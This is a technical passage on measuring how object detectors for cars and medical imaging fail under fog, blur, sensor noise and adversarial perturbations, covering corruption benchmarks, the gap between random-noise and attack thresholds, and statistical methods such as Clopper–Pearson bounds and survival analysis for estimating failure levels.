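To test with unintended noise, the tester picks a disturbance such as fog, adds it to the images at rising levels, and records failures using the criterion in the specification. Each image needs one run of the detector per level, or several if the noise is random. This takes far less computation than an attack, which has to search for the most damaging change. The difficulty is the scale, because fog, blur and sensor noise have no common unit.

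### Physical units

Sensor noise has two main sources. Photon noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average count. Read noise is a roughly constant error that the electronics add when they read out the pixel. If a pixel collects N electrons on average and the read noise is r electrons, the total standard deviation is √(N + r²).

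If 10,000 electrons correspond to the full 255 grey levels in daylight and the read noise is 5 electrons, a pixel at grey level 128 collects about 5,020 electrons, with a standard deviation of √(5,020 + 25) = 71 electrons, or 1.8 grey levels. At night the camera might amplify the signal tenfold, so that 1,000 electrons fill the scale. The same grey level then represents 502 electrons, with a standard deviation of 23 electrons, or 5.9 grey levels. These figures are close to the 2 and 6 grey levels in the earlier car camera example. Adding the same random noise to every pixel is only an approximation, because photon noise grows with brightness. The camera's noise reduction also changes the noise pattern.

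Motion blur is measured by its width in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car turning at 20 degrees a second shifts the image by about 350 pixels a second, so a 10-millisecond exposure smears it by 3.5 pixels, while a pedestrian half a metre wide is only 11 pixels across at 44 metres. JPEG compression has a quality setting, usually from 1 to 100, but encoders interpret it differently, so the specification should name both the encoder and the setting.

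The density of fog has a physical measure too, the attenuation coefficient β. At distance D, an object keeps a share e^(−βD) of its contrast, and visibility is roughly 3/β. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on clear street scenes and tested it on copies of such scenes with realistic synthetic fog. The visibility and contrast figures in this table follow from the formulas:

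| β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 44 metres | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 100% | 36.4 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 80% | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 64% | 25.1 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 41% | 18.7 |

If a team's car may drive in visibility down to 300 metres, such a table shows that a detector like this one would lose about 31 percent of its mAP at that limit.

### Severity grades and the COCO benchmark

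Corruption benchmarks replace these units with a severity grade from 1 to 5. Michaelis and colleagues built the best-known one for detectors, COCO-C, by adapting Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark for image classifiers. It applies 15 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression, to the COCO validation photographs. Applying each corruption at five severities gives 75 altered copies of the data set. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15, because the benchmark measures how well a detector performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. They can use four other corruptions during development.

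The main score, mean performance under corruption, averages mAP over the 15 corruptions and five severities. Dividing it by the mAP on clean images gives the relative performance. A standard Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on clean COCO photographs and 18.2 on the corrupted ones, so it kept 50.2 percent of its clean score. It kept 60.4 percent on the simpler PASCAL VOC photographs but only 33.4 percent on the Cityscapes street scenes, which contain many small objects.

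The two scores can give different impressions of the same detectors. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, its clean mAP rose to 41.3 and its corrupted mAP to 23.4. Its relative performance improved from 50.2 to 56.6 percent, but corruption still lowered its mAP by about 18 points, as it had with the smaller backbone.

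Neither score can show where detections begin to fail. A detector that scores 30 on fourteen corruptions and 0 on the fifteenth averages 28, so it would rank above one that scores 27 on all fifteen. If the fifteenth is fog, that ranking is wrong for a car that has to drive in fog. A team can still use the benchmark's software, which runs on images of any size, but the team should report results for each corruption and severity level separately and look up the physical setting behind each level.

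A grade also doesn't measure how much an image has changed. Michaelis and colleagues compared the average pixel change from each corruption with the share of performance that Faster R-CNN kept. The correlation was weak and unexpectedly positive (r = 0.45), so the detector tended to keep more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness change pixels across the whole image but leave local detail in place. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, changes few pixels but severely reduced performance.

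A large gain on synthetic corruptions can come with only a small gain in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted in the style of various artworks, which raised performance on the corrupted street scenes from 12.2 to 17.2. On real photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K, the same method raised mAP by a point or less, from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The rain test was also mild, because many photographs labelled "rainy" show only wet roads.

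### Recent results: small and distant objects

Newer detectors still lose much of their performance under these disturbances. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects a text prompt names, under simulated air turbulence, motion blur and pixelation. For pixelation at severity s, they shrank the image's width and height by a factor of 2ˢ and enlarged it again, which leaves half the detail in each direction at severity 1 and one thirty-second at severity 5.

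Performance began to fall at around severity 3, where a 640 × 480 photograph has only as much detail as an 80 × 60 one. Each grade doubles the factor by which resolution is reduced, so the grades locate the threshold only roughly. Adding factors of 5, 6 and 7 between severities 2 and 3 would locate it more precisely. Some detectors scored close to zero at severities 4 and 5, so comparing them at those grades reveals little.

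Scores on clean images did not reliably predict scores on pixelated ones. GLIP-T and the largest YOLO-World model had mAPs of 46.6 and 47.5 on clean COCO photographs, but 26.2 and 12.6 on pixelated ones. Pathak and colleagues attribute most such differences to the backbone. Detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of their performance even when the rest of their design and training differed, and large transformer backbones did best.

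The choice of images also affected the results. Detectors withstood noise much better on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on those of 32 × 32 or less, and they did best on images with fewer than three objects. On ODinW-13, a set of 13 collections in which about half the images contain a single object, detectors kept about 60 percent of their performance at severity 4, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. A pedestrian at 44 metres, 39 pixels high and about 11 wide, covers less than half the area of a 32 × 32 square. A test on large, isolated objects would therefore overstate how well a car's detector works under noise at the distance where the car has to start braking.

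### Recent results: fog, low sun and obstruction

In work for NIST, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested detection throughout a car's approach to a stop sign at 30 mph in the CARLA simulator. Five weather settings at three levels each, combined with four degrees of obstruction, gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios, and a further 1,056 used harsher conditions. Five detectors, including YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, ran on each image. They passed a scenario if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stayed at or above 0.75.

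Many scenarios passed. Among the weather settings, dense fog and a low sun did the most harm. The following cases are among those that Vassilev and colleagues selected to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common failures are:

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hiding part of the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
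| Heavy rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree hiding part of the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Dense fog and low sun, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance harmed detection more on a clear day than the tree did in heavy rain and fog, at least at the stopping distance. Varying only the weather would not have revealed this. Confidence also didn't always rise as the car approached. With the altered sign on a clear day, it fell from about 0.65 at 35 metres to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, then recovered before falling again to 0.42 at 16.55 metres.

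An average score of 0.75 over five detectors is a strict standard. At an average of 0.40 or 0.70, several of them may well have found the sign at a normal confidence threshold. The averages near zero are clearer failures, because Vassilev and colleagues counted any score below 0.20 as zero. The test is too lenient about rain, however, because they kept the dry-road stopping distance for the rainy scenarios. With a reaction time of one second, their formula gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Rain can therefore double the distance at which the car needs to detect the sign while shortening the distance at which the detector finds it.

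Results were similar in two drives on a real road with a person partly blocking the sign. At 25 mph, average confidence was zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. On the slower drive, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres but dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. A tester who sampled only a few distances could miss such a drop.

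Vassilev and colleagues caution that CARLA simplifies weather and produces sharp images even at high speed. It also sets fog density as a percentage rather than an attenuation coefficient. A team therefore can't compare a setting of 67 percent with a visibility limit until it measures how fast contrast falls with distance in the simulated images.

### Why random noise needs a larger epsilon

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the effects of adversarial changes to an image add up, while those of random changes mostly cancel. Both kinds of noise can be measured in grey levels, so the same reasoning shows how far apart their failure thresholds should be. Suppose that a pedestrian's score exceeds the confidence threshold by a margin m, and that small changes to the image affect the score linearly. Let gᵢ be the change in the score when pixel value i increases by one grey level. A perturbation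 δ then changes the score by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An attack that shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by ε × Σ|gᵢ|, so the detection fails at

ε(attack) = m / Σ|gᵢ|.

Suppose each pixel value changes by an independent random amount, distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. Each change has variance ε²/3, so the total change in the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂/√3, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. With many pixel values, the total roughly follows a normal distribution.

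Random noise has no single threshold, because one draw may hide the pedestrian and the next may not. The tester has to choose a failure probability p. Let z_p be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p, which is 2.33 for p = 1 percent. The pedestrian is lost with probability p at

ε(random) = √3 × m / (z_p × ‖g‖₂).

Dividing the second threshold by the first removes the margin:

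ε(random) / ε(attack) = √3 × Σ|gᵢ| / (z_p × ‖g‖₂).

The sum of the absolute entries is at most √n times the Euclidean length, and it reaches that limit when all the entries have the same absolute value. For a 640 × 640 colour image, √n is about 1,109, so with p = 1 percent the ratio is at most 1.732 × 1,109 / 2.326, or about 825. If the entries vary like draws from a normal distribution, the ratio is about 660.

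This relation comes from work on image classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) showed in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks are clearly distinct. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the square-root relation from linear classifiers to more general ones in *Robustness of classifiers*. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, covered other norms, including the maximum-change norm used here. They checked their estimate on 200 photographs with VGG-19, a deep image classifier, by finding the noise level at which 1.5 percent of random draws changed the label. The estimate was close for every norm they tried.

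The same formulas can be used in reverse, to estimate the smallest change that causes a miss from the failure rate in random noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 6 grey levels hides a pedestrian in 1 percent of draws, the nearest image in which the detector misses the pedestrian lies at a Euclidean distance of about 2.33 × 6 = 14 grey levels. Spread evenly over 1.2 million values, that is about a hundredth of a grey level each. Even a low failure rate in random noise therefore implies that a tiny computed change would hide the pedestrian, at least inside the software, where rounding does not remove it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue on similar grounds that failures under random noise and under attack have the same underlying cause. They recommend that developers of defences against attacks also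 test them on corruption benchmarks.

### When the approximation breaks

The figure of 825 is an upper limit, and the ratio for a real object can be far lower. If the score depends only on the pixels inside the box of the pedestrian at 44 metres, about 39 × 11 × 3 = 1,287 values matter instead of 1.2 million, and the ratio is at most 27. If only one value matters, the gap nearly disappears, as Franceschi and colleagues point out, because random noise has an even chance of moving that value in the harmful direction.

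The next assumption to fail is linearity. At a ratio of 825, an object with an attack threshold of half a grey level would have a random threshold of 412 grey levels, which is more than the whole pixel scale. The score stops responding in proportion to the noise long before that point. Franceschi and colleagues require the boundary between two outputs to be nearly flat around the image, over a region large enough to contain the random noise. If the score curves downwards, random noise lowers it on average as well as scattering it, and this average drop grows with the square of ε. Pixel values also can't go below 0 or above 255, so noise near those limits is no longer symmetric.

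A detector loses an object only when every suitable box fails, so estimating the two thresholds from the best box's margin alone can also underestimate both. The tester can still use the formula to check whether a measured gap between the thresholds for the two kinds of noise is plausible, but not to calculate one threshold from the other instead of measuring it.

Finally, the noise may be correlated across pixels. If every value rises by the same ε, as in a change of brightness, the score changes by ε × |Σgᵢ|. The entries of the gradient mostly cancel when their signs are mixed, but if they all have the same sign, a brightness change in the harmful direction does as much damage as the attack. In Franceschi and colleagues' formula for correlated noise, the threshold likewise falls when the noise is concentrated in directions to which the score is sensitive.

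### Random noise and attacks on the same detector

In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested one detector with adversarial and unintended noise at the same strengths: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. The detector was a Faster R-CNN with a redundant output code designed to reveal disturbed images, and it had an mAP of 32.3 on clean BDD100K images. The attacks were four versions of TOG, each with ten steps. The unintended disturbances were Gaussian noise, which adds a normally distributed amount to each value, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

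In this experiment, epsilon is the root-mean-square change, not the maximum. For Gaussian noise it equals the standard deviation, so some values change by several times epsilon. The attacks cap each individual change at epsilon, so their root-mean-square change can't exceed that of the noise. The attacks therefore have no size advantage in this comparison.

All four attacks lowered mAP steadily as epsilon rose, though the attack that creates false detections was slightly weaker than the rest. The two disturbances had no effect up to an epsilon of 4 and only a slight effect above that, even at 16. The contrast was sharper on PASCAL VOC photographs, where the attacks brought mAP close to zero from 4 grey levels upwards, while the disturbances were only starting to lower it at that level.

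These results agree with the direction the theory predicts but don't measure the ratio, because mAP pools objects with very different thresholds. For Gaussian noise, the limit on the ratio is √n / z_p, or just under 480 for a 640 × 640 image and a failure probability of 1 percent. An object that an attack can hide at 0.25 grey levels could then withstand random noise of up to about 120. Some precision was lost soon after 4, so the objects involved must have had much lower attack thresholds or much lower ratios. The distant pedestrian, for example, has a lower ratio. With 1,287 relevant values, its limit is about 15, so an attack threshold of 0.25 would correspond to a random threshold of no more than about 4. To measure the ratio, a tester would have to find both thresholds for each object.

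Salt-and-pepper noise did more damage than Gaussian noise on the PASCAL VOC photographs at the same epsilon, which matches Michaelis and colleagues' result for impulse noise. In a mid-grey image, an epsilon of 4 turns only about one pixel in 1,000 black or white, and an epsilon of 16 about one in 64. The comparison shows that two kinds of unintended noise can do different amounts of damage even when the root-mean-square change in grey levels is the same.

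### What each test can stand in for

If a proof shows that no allowed change of up to 4 grey levels can make the detector lose a pedestrian, then no accidental disturbance of that size can either, whatever its pattern. Only such a proof lets a result for intended noise fully cover unintended noise; a failed attack is not enough. Even then, it covers little of what happens on a road. For example, if a coat has a pixel value of 60 and the fog around it has a value of 200, the coat's value rises to about 142 at 44 metres with β = 0.02. This change of 82 grey levels is roughly ten times a budget of 8.

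Passing a random-noise test is almost no evidence of robustness to attacks, as the gap on PASCAL VOC shows. It supports a claim about the noise the tester drew, at a stated level and failure rate. With enough independent draws, this claim can become a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. That is often the claim a team needs for sensor noise, provided the simulated noise matches the camera's.

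Independent random noise also poorly represents structured disturbances, such as lens flare, reflections, droplets on the lens, or a vehicle in front of a sign. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) distinguish noise that changes gradually as a vehicle moves, such as blur or low contrast, from noise that appears abruptly, such as flare. They tested a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Shiny surfaces deflected some beams, so the car detected gaps where there were walls. An earlier study of the same kind of car had found far fewer crashes when the experimenters covered those surfaces. In Waite and colleagues' experiments, the abrupt noise caused the largest control errors. They call this noise adversarial, although nobody designed it. Lidar scans are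 very different from photographs, so the result gives a reason to test cameras for flare and reflections but doesn't show how much harm these do.

Alarms that detect disturbed images also need separate tests on unintended noise. Görnhardt and colleagues tested an alarm that looks for inconsistencies in the detector's output. They scored how well it separated disturbed from clean PASCAL VOC images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 93.9 for TOG's general attack but only 50.2 for Gaussian noise and 51.2 for salt-and-pepper noise, although both kinds of noise reduced the detector's performance at the higher levels. A team that tested this alarm only against attacks would not discover that it fails to warn of a failing sensor.

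For structured disturbances, the tester can search for the worst case without computing noise pixel by pixel. Flare has a position, a size and a brightness, and an obstruction has a position and a width. The tester can fix the brightness of the flare, try it at a few hundred positions, and count the pedestrian as lost if the detector misses them at any position. Repeating this at increasing brightness gives a threshold in a unit the team can measure on its own camera. This search is feasible because flare has only a few adjustable quantities, whereas an attack on a 640 × 640 image has 1.2 million.

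## Estimating the level at which detections begin to fail

The tests so far produce a long list of outcomes, such as an attack hiding one pedestrian at 4 grey levels but not at 2, or random noise hiding another in 3 draws out of 100. To compare these outcomes with a requirement, the team has to estimate the noise level at which detections begin to fail and work out how far chance could have shifted that estimate.

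### The threshold of one object

Let A(ε) be the set of altered images that the test allows at level ε. The threshold of an object o is then

ε*(o) = the smallest ε for which the detector fails on o in at least one image in A(ε).

The 2024 paper *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* addresses nearly the same problem, that of finding the smallest change that pushes an object's class score below the confidence threshold after NMS. If a specification also sets an IoU limit, the object can fail in more ways, so the smallest change that causes a failure can only be the same size or smaller.

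The tester can find the threshold by bisection, which halves the possible range with each attack. For a range of 0 to 16 grey levels, the steps are:

1. Run the detector on the clean image. If it misses the object, the threshold is 0.
2. Attack at 16 grey levels. If the detector still finds the object, record the threshold as "above 16" and stop.
3. Otherwise, attack at the midpoint of the range, which is 8 at first. If the detector loses the object, keep the lower half of the range. If not, keep the upper half.
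4. Repeat step 3 until the range is 0.25 grey levels wide.

Narrowing a range of 16 grey levels to 0.25 by repeated halving takes six attack runs, since 16 / 0.25 = 2⁶. Suppose an attack can hide a pedestrian with any budget of at least 2.6 grey levels. The detector misses the pedestrian at 8 and 4, detects them at 2, misses them at 3, detects them at 2.5 and misses them at 2.75, so the threshold lies between 2.5 and 2.75. Noise stored in an 8-bit file can only change pixels by whole grey levels, so four runs are enough in that case.

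The upper end of that range is certain, but the only evidence for the lower end is that an attack failed at 2.5. If a single attack fails by chance at 8, the search moves to the range from 8 to 16 and never returns, so it reports a threshold for the pedestrian more than three times the real value. Running a second attack at half the reported threshold, with more restarts, would catch most errors of this size.

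When an attack succeeds, the tester can try weaker noise without computing it afresh, by multiplying the existing noise by 0.8 and rerunning the detector, which takes a fraction of a second. If noise of 4 grey levels still hides the pedestrian after this reduction, the threshold is at most 3.2 grey levels.

Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest damaging change, so they need no bisection. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several of these attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* and kept the smallest change found for each image. With a Euclidean norm and 4,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image, their combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended classifiers, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For the maximum-change norm, they did so on 10 of 13. A detector would need its own set of attacks, because the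 models tested were all image classifiers.

Bisection may also take longer than the arithmetic suggests. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched 200 levels for each image with a verifier, a program that tries to prove whether a damaging change exists. Bisection should need at most 8 queries, but it took 12.7 on average and 74 in the worst case, because some queries ran out of time or memory. Running two queries at once cut the average wait per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used about a quarter more processor time. A tester with several graphics cards could likewise run attacks at two levels at once.

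### Why worst-case failures can't decrease

The worst-case number of lost objects cannot fall as epsilon grows, because every change allowed at one epsilon is also allowed at any larger one. This holds for any detector whose output depends only on the image.

A measured failure curve can still dip, because an attack may find a damaging image at 2 grey levels and miss it at 4. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as the budget grows. The tester should use the attack-strength checks to look for the cause, then count any object lost at one level as lost at every higher level.

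A total can hide this problem. Suppose an attack hides 141 of 300 objects at 4 grey levels and 231 at 8. The curve rises, but if the detector still finds 15 of the 141 at 8, the attack at 8 missed noise that the tester had already found at 4. The correct count at 8 is therefore 246. Detecting this weakness requires comparing results object by object.

Under random noise, a detection that fails at one level may succeed at a higher one. Gaussian noise drawn at a standard deviation of 8 grey levels has a different pattern from noise drawn at 4, so the detector may find a pedestrian at 8 whom it missed at 4. Even the average failure rate can fall as noise increases, for instance when a little noise lowers an object's score and more noise raises it again. The tester should therefore not count an object as missed at a higher level just because it was missed at a lower one. If the failure rate exceeds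 the limit at 4 and drops below it at 8, the tester should report 4.

Each object also needs many random draws of noise. If the noise makes the detector miss a pedestrian 1 percent of the time, a test with 20 draws has an 82 percent chance of finding no failure. Scaling the same noise patterns to every level makes the curve smoother, because the differences between levels no longer come from different draws.

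### What "begins to fail" can mean

With a threshold for each of N objects, the failure rate at any level is

F(ε) = (number of objects with ε* ≤ ε) / N.

Scionis and colleagues plot the opposite quantity, the share of images with thresholds above ε. Since attacks can only overestimate a threshold, the measured F is never higher than the true worst-case rate for the same objects. The team then has to choose a point on the curve:

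| Definition | What it suits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| First failure in the sample | Finding weak cases to investigate | It falls as the sample grows |
| 5 percent of objects lost | Accepting or rejecting a detector | It depends on a few objects, so it needs a large sample |
| 50 percent of objects lost | Tracking changes between versions | It is far above any safe level |
| mAP below a required value | Comparing with published results | It can hide the loss of one class or of small objects |

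The level at which the first detection fails is the most literal reading of "begins to fail", but it depends on the test set as well as the detector. Suppose 1 percent of all objects have thresholds of 1 grey level or less. A random sample of 30 objects has a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. A team with a larger test set will therefore usually report a lower threshold for the same detector. A single wrong annotation can also produce a first failure.

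The 50 percent level, the epsilon at which a detector loses half its objects, can be estimated much more reliably than the level at which detections begin to fail, because many objects fail on either side of it. But it is nearly useless for deciding whether to accept a detector. Two detectors could both lose half their objects at 4 grey levels, even if one loses 1 percent at 2 grey levels and the other loses 20 percent.

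An mAP limit must also be set as either a fixed value or a share of the clean score, the latter being what Görnhardt and colleagues report. If the limit is 80 percent of the clean score, a detector that drops from 60 to 48 passes, and so does one that drops from 30 to 24. The ratio measures sensitivity to noise well, but a vehicle depends on how well the detector actually detects objects under noise.

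*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that published results are hard to compare because some studies report the success rate at a fixed budget and others report the median perturbation size. A team that records each object's threshold can calculate both.

The confidence threshold can determine whether a detector counts as having failed under any of these definitions. Liang and colleagues' patch hid 61.9 percent of people from RT-DETRv2 at a threshold of 0.5 but 49.8 percent at 0.25, which would fall just short of a 50 percent limit.

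For a safety requirement, a failure threshold with a low limit, such as the 5 percent level in the table, is usually best. Deciding whether to accept or reject a detector requires testing only at the noise level stated in the requirement. If the hospital requires that no more than 1 percent of tumours be lost at 8 grey levels, it can use most of its computing time for tests at 8 and the rest for tests at other levels to see how much margin there is.

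### A worked example

Suppose a team attacks 300 objects, each in a separate image, all of which the detector finds at level 0. The limit is 5 percent of objects lost, and the team wants 95 percent confidence that the detector meets it. After carrying successes upward, the results are:

| Level (grey levels) | Objects lost | Share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 12 | 4% | 6.4% |
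| 4 | 141 | 47% | 52% |
| 8 | 246 | 82% | 86% |
| 16 | 291 | 97% | 98% |

The share rises from 47 percent at 4 to 82 percent at 8. Because the levels double, it makes sense to interpolate between them on a logarithmic scale. The share reaches 50 percent 3/35 of the way from 4 to 8 on that scale, at 4 × 2^(3/35), or about 4.2. Allowing for sampling error, the 50 percent level is between about 3.8 and 4.8.

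Level 2 looks acceptable, since 4 percent is below the limit of 5. But another 300 objects might have given a different count. The upper bound in the table is the failure rate p at which a sample of n objects would show x or fewer failures only 5 percent of the time:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n. For 12 failures in 300 objects, p is 6.4 percent, which exceeds the limit. Only level 1 passes, and noise in a stored file can't take a level between 1 and 2, so the team can claim 1 grey level.

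This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. The common shortcut of adding 1.645 standard errors gives 5.9 percent at level 2, which is too low, and gives a bound of zero when nothing fails. The exact bound is safer for small counts, and most statistics software includes it.

With 300 objects, the team can claim a failure rate below 5 percent only if no more than 8 fail. Level 2 might meet this limit with a larger sample. If its observed failure rate stayed at 4 percent, testing about 1,300 objects would bring the upper bound down to 5 percent.

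Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a large sample, even if no detection fails. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of no failures among n objects is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 299. The hospital therefore needs to test 299 tumours without losing a detection to claim a rate under 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, or 473 if one detection is lost. The earlier requirement for the car, success in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches, would take 2,995 approaches without a failure.

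Testing several noise levels gives a detector several chances to pass by luck. The team can avoid this by starting at the lowest level and stopping at the first one that the detector does not pass. The true worst-case rate never falls as the noise level rises, so the team would overstate the detector's robustness only if it passed by luck at the first level where the true rate exceeds the limit. The chance of that is at most 5 percent. If the team tests many versions of the detector and reports the best one, it needs a stricter bound or a fresh set of images.

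These bounds describe how often this attack would succeed on similar objects, and they don't account for the attack being weak. At level 1, the pass would become a failure if a stronger attack hid just six more of the 300 objects.

### Objects the detector already missed

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and Bosman and colleagues leave out the cases that a model already gets wrong without noise, which can change whether a detector passes.

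Suppose the 300 objects in the example came from 320 annotated ones, and the detector missed the other 20 without any noise. Its miss rate over all 320 is 6.3 percent at level 0, 7.2 percent at level 1 and 10 percent at level 2. The detector therefore exceeds a 5 percent limit on all missed objects before the test adds any noise, but still meets a 5 percent limit on lost detections at level 1. The requirement has to state which of the two rates it limits.

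In a worst-case test, an object missed in the original image counts as missed at every noise level, because leaving the image unchanged is always allowed. Random noise can occasionally make the detector find such an object. The tester should count these new detections separately so that they don't offset the detections lost to noise.

### Objects in the same image

The bounds in the table assume that each object is an independent trial. Objects in one image share its lighting, blur and background, so the detector may miss several together. If the 300 objects came from 60 images with five each, the sample would contain less information than 300 independent trials.

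A rough correction is to divide the number of objects by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of objects per image and r is the correlation between failures in the same image. With m = 5 and r = 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so the 300 objects count as about 136 independent ones. The upper bound at level 1 then rises from 2.6 to about 4 percent, and level 1 still passes.

A better method is to resample whole images, a form of bootstrap:

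1. Draw 60 images at random from the 60, allowing repeats.
2. Count every object in the drawn images, and calculate the share lost at each level.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the value that 95 percent of the results do not exceed as the upper bound.

The same procedure works for mAP, which has no simple formula for its uncertainty, but it is unreliable when there are few failures. If all three objects lost at level 1 were in one image, the bound would depend entirely on how often the draws included that image. If no object failed, every draw would give zero, so the bound would also be zero.

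In those cases the team can treat each image as one trial and count it as failed if the detector loses any object in it. If none of 60 images fails, the team can claim only that the detector loses something in fewer than 4.9 percent of images, even if the images contain 300 objects. Video needs an even larger unit, because a hundred frames of one pedestrian show a single approach, so the team should resample whole approaches.

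### Thresholds known only to lie between two levels

The worked example gives only a range for each object's threshold. Of the 300 thresholds, 3 are at most 1 grey level, 9 are between 1 and 2, 129 between 2 and 4, 105 between 4 and 8, 45 between 8 and 16, and 9 above 16. The average can be estimated from the midpoints of these ranges, but the last range has no upper limit, so its nine thresholds need an assumed value. The average is about 5.8 grey levels if they are all 20 and about 7.0 if they are all 60, while the median is the same in both cases.

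Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles such data. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study and others died at an unknown time between two check-ups. Here epsilon replaces time, and losing the object replaces death. The survival function S(ε) is the share of objects with thresholds above ε, or 1 − F(ε).

When every object has a result at every level, the best estimate of S at each level is the share of objects that survived. Turnbull's estimator is useful when results are missing. Suppose the attack at 8 crashed for one object, which the detector found at 4 and lost at 16. The object's threshold could be anywhere between 4 and 16, so the estimator divides the object between the ranges 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 in proportion to the number of other objects in each. With 105 objects in the lower range and 45 in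 the upper one, it assigns 70 percent of the object to the lower range and 30 percent to the upper, then updates the totals and repeats the division until the totals stop changing.

This assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the thresholds. If runs time out mainly on objects that are hard to hide, the estimate will be wrong. Bosman and colleagues were more cautious and, when the verifier could not settle the levels in a gap, recorded the highest level below the gap that it had proved safe. They did this in 61 of 2,301 cases. An attack can't prove that a level is safe, so the same rule applied to attack results would still give only an estimate.

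A team can also fit a smooth curve. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of language models, lists the usual formulas. With epsilon in place of time, the log-normal curve is

S(ε) = 1 − Φ((ln ε − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ sets the median and σ the spread. An object with a threshold between 2 and 4 contributes S(2) − S(4) to the likelihood, and one that survives 16 contributes S(16). The software picks the μ and σ that make all the results together most probable.

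Bosman and colleagues found some evidence for the log-normal shape. The thresholds of 11 out of 12 conventionally trained classifiers of handwritten digits were consistent with it, but those of most networks trained on attacked images were not. The researchers had only about 100 training images and 100 test images per network, too few for their statistical test to check the fit well among the lowest 1 percent of thresholds, which matter most for safety.

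In the worked example, a log-normal curve with a median of 4.2 and σ = 0.71 matches the results at levels 4, 8 and 16 almost exactly. At level 2, it predicts that the detector loses 15 percent of objects, but the test found 4 percent. A Weibull curve, another common choice, predicts about 25 percent when fitted to the same three levels. Both curves overestimate the failure rate here, but with other data they could just as easily underestimate it. A fitted curve is fine for estimating the median, but the team should measure low failure rates directly.

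### Size, distance and class

A single threshold can conceal a group of objects that fail much earlier. Suppose that 60 of the 300 objects are distant pedestrians less than 50 pixels high, and that they account for 9 of the 12 losses at level 2:

| Group | Objects | Lost at level 1 | Lost at level 2 | 95% upper bound at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrians | 60 | 3 (5%) | 9 (15%) | 25% |
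| All others | 240 | 0 (0%) | 3 (1.3%) | 3.2% |

The other objects pass at level 2, but the distant pedestrians don't pass even at level 1, where the upper bound on the loss rate is 12.4 percent (3 losses in 60). The overall pass at level 1 therefore doesn't show that the detector is reliable on the pedestrians for whom the car has to start braking.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of objects. If distant pedestrians make up half of the objects on the road instead of a fifth, the failure rate at level 2 rises from 4 percent to 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 8.1 percent. The team should either sample objects in realistic proportions or reweight the groups afterwards to match those proportions.

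It takes at least 59 objects without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a group's failure rate is below 5 percent, so a group of 60 is too small if even one object fails. The team should decide before the test which groups need their own limit and collect enough objects for each. If the team searches through 20 groups afterwards, at least one will usually look weak by chance, although such a group may deserve a new test.

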